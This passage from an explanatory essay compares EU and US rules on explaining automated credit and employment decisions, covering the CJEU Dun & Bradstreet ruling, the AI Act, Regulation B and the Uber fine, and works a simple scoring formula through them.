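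The judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result. This lets a national court accept a counterfactual explanation but doesn't oblige any company to give one. It also leaves open whether one counterfactual is enough or whether the person should learn how the result varies more generally.

### Who decides what stays secret

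Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who wanted to see how COMPAS worked, had no such procedure.

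More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling in CK's case and the CJEU's judgment. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the new standard in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later loosened its version. Since February 2026, companies there may make significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, except where the decisions involve sensitive data such as health records.

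### Newer European rights

Borrowers in the EU have had a broader right since 20 November 2026, when the revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. According to the SmarterArticles blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), applicants can ask for a person to step in, get a clear explanation of how the lender assessed their credit, and respond to it. They can also have the lender review both the assessment and the refusal. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

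Górski points out that this right applies whenever automated processing is "involved". Suppose a loan officer reads the applicant's score of 66, considers the whole file carefully and refuses the loan. The officer's judgement may take the decision outside Article 22, but the directive still covers it.

The directive also restricts credit assessments to relevant and accurate information about borrowers' income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Researchers have tried adding data from applicants' social networks to credit scores, but a lender would struggle to justify that under this rule, whether it used a neural network or a simple formula.

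Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers credit and other uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including recruitment and life insurance pricing. Someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, as long as they relied on the system's output.

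Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so Górski concludes that credit applicants have to use the directive instead. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, so anyone relying on it should check the amended text for the current date.

Article 86 may also require less than the CJEU does. An employer could perhaps answer that software ranked the candidates and a manager rejected everyone outside the top twenty for lack of experience. That answer describes the system's role and the main element of the decision without revealing how the software ranked anyone. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) criticises Article 86 on other grounds, as weak on enforceability and accountability.

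### What Uber did wrong

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers whom they flagged for possible fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and could shut drivers out permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out.

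The regulator found that Uber broke the law by letting machines make these decisions alone and by not telling drivers enough about them. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which reached the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has since stopped the practices but has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

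Anyone can understand a rule that removes drivers whose ratings stay below a limit. Publishing it might have dealt with the second violation, but not the first. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. A company can therefore break Article 22 even with a fully transparent rule. It can also comply while using a black box, if someone with the authority to overrule the system properly reviews each case.

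### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The main American rule is narrower and older. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which supplies the details, the lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice, which must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't specific enough.

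The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons for a decision is unlikely to help. It also says that a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

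The loan formula was 50 + 8 × missed payments − 2 × years in the job, and our applicant has three missed payments and four years. Suppose that applicants average one missed payment and six years in the job, while those who barely qualify average two missed payments and three years:

| Compared with | Missed payments | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16 points worse | 4 points worse |
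| Those who barely qualified | 8 points worse | 2 points better |

With the first comparison, the notice would list both factors. With the second, time in the job counts in the applicant's favour, so the notice would omit it. Both notices would be lawful. For a formula like this one, the comparisons use the same arithmetic as SHAP, so American lenders were using a simple form of feature attribution long before anyone applied the technique to neural networks. They have also long been free to choose the comparison group, which Bordt and colleagues regard as a weakness of post-hoc explanations.

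### Two circulars that no longer stand

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complicated models. In 2022 it said that using complex or opaque technology was no defence for breaking the law, and in 2023 that the reasons a lender gives must be accurate and specific. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) summarises both circulars.

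The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement anyway, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, observes in a 2025 note that the bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents.

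The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) note in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A lender still can't excuse a vague notice on the grounds that it uses boosted trees, but it has less reason to fear the CFPB. The bureau has said it won't prioritize action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance while it reviews the documents.

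The 2026 guidance on model risk from the OCC and two other American bank supervisors covers whether a bank's models are sound, not what the bank must tell a customer it refuses. But according to Darapaneni and colleagues, a Colorado law will require explanations from 1 January 2027, and Rijo reports that California's duties for automated decision-making apply from the same day.

A lender may use a model nobody can see inside if it can still work out the true main reasons for each refusal. The law therefore does not support Dario Amodei's claim that it keeps lenders from using such models. Finding the true reasons is hard for some models, but exact attributions for boosted trees largely meet this condition.

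### One refusal under both sets of rules

The refused applicant scored 66, six points above the limit. The table covers three cases, in which the lender sends only the formula, only a list of attributions or only a counterfactual. No court has ruled on such an example, so the table is only an interpretation of the rules.

| What the lender sends | Under the GDPR | Under Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
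| The formula and the limit of 60 | Probably enough with the applicant's data and a plain sentence about how it works | Not enough until the lender names the main reasons |
| Missed payments +16, years in the job +4 | Shows which data counted, but needs words to say what the numbers mean | Supplies the reasons to list |
| "With two missed payments, you would have qualified" | Resembles the answer that the CJEU suggested a court could accept | Identifies one reason but may omit another |

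The two systems could treat the same letter differently. Suppose the lender truthfully writes only that seven years in the job would have been enough. A European court might accept that. But the letter leaves out missed payments, which raised the score most, and in the United States Regulation B doesn't allow a notice to omit a main reason.

The formula is the most useful explanation for the applicant because it shows every combination that would have led to approval. An applicant who also knows the averages can derive the other two explanations from it. But neither system requires the lender to send the formula. If the lender replaced it with boosted trees, the lender could still send much the same list or counterfactual, and the applicant might never know the model had changed.

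If one of the missed payments belongs to another person, the applicant mainly needs to see the record. The CJEU treats this as a separate right, under which people can see the data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a refused applicant see the credit report the lender used and dispute errors in it. Removing that payment lowers the score to 58, so the applicant qualifies whichever explanation the lender sent.

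### Correct explanations that don't help

Górski thinks lenders can obey these laws without telling applicants anything useful, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". Engineers built most explanation methods to improve their own models. An applicant who receives SHAP values or a table of weights gets a technically correct answer but doesn't know what to do with it.

The argument depends on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a conclusion and what justifies it. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but not an account of the brain activity behind the ruling. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't write only that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency shouldn't be able to say only that the agency did.

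For our applicant, a justification might state that the bank's policy is to refuse people with more than two missed payments and less than seven years in their job, and give the share of past borrowers with similar records who defaulted. None of the three explanations above includes that share. The applicant could dispute it by asking how similar those borrowers were. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board has endorsed also ask companies to explain why they consider each category of data relevant, which the formula doesn't show.

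Górski's evidence is weaker than the argument. Some of it comes from studies in which lawyers read texts with highlights on the passages an AI had rated as important, and didn't know how to interpret the highlights. Tax lawyers found such explanations unlike anything they worked with. These were professionals reading documents, not borrowers reading a refusal, and Górski doesn't test whether written justifications would serve borrowers better. The claim that formulas and weights are useless to consumers also seems too broad, since many people could use a formula with two inputs, even if hardly anyone could use one with 42.

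A lender can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why its model rejected the applicant. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a set of logical rules to keep them accurate, and acknowledges that these models sometimes invent facts. If the draft cites a low income when the lender's model relied on something else, the applicant will focus their effort on the wrong thing. The draft would also fail the CJEU's requirement to describe what the company did. A justification therefore has to come with a faithful explanation.

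Legal scholars who know the technical methods are also dissatisfied with them. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) sets out the properties explanations would need under several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It concludes that these properties differ by area and that current methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness. According to SmarterArticles, a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

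### Whether anyone can change the decision

If explanations so often disappoint, the law might do better to focus on whether a person can get a wrong decision changed. The CJEU comes close to this position when it says that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people use their rights to respond to the decision and contest it.

Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with the faulty COMPAS form, left prison because the parole board was allowed to release him despite his score. Louisiana's board can't release prisoners whom its algorithm rates above low risk, so even a perfect explanation of the rating wouldn't help them with the board.

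In interviews for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), people who work on regulating AI in government described the two goals as connected but hard to combine. One said that "explainable AI does not fit into the justification of legal decisions". Another complained that technical explanations are often missing only because nobody thought about them at the start of a project.

People can't effectively contest a decision if they don't know what to contest, which is why the CJEU requires an explanation first. The right to contest also depends on how the reviewer checks the decision. A reviewer who reruns the model on the same data will get the same answer and may confirm it. A regulator could find out whether this happens by asking lenders how many refusals they reverse after a review, and why.

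Whether the model is a formula or a black box matters only for some complaints. If the applicant proves that a missed payment belongs to someone else, an official can correct the record and rerun either kind of model. But suppose all three missed payments are genuine, and the applicant missed two of them while in hospital, which no input records. With the formula, the official can see that each missed payment added eight points, and that disregarding even one would bring the score below the limit. With a black box, the official could delete the two payments and rerun the model, but that would show only how the model scores people who missed one payment. If some of those people differ from the applicant in ways the official can't see, the new score could be misleading, and the official has to decide how far to trust it without knowing what it depends on.
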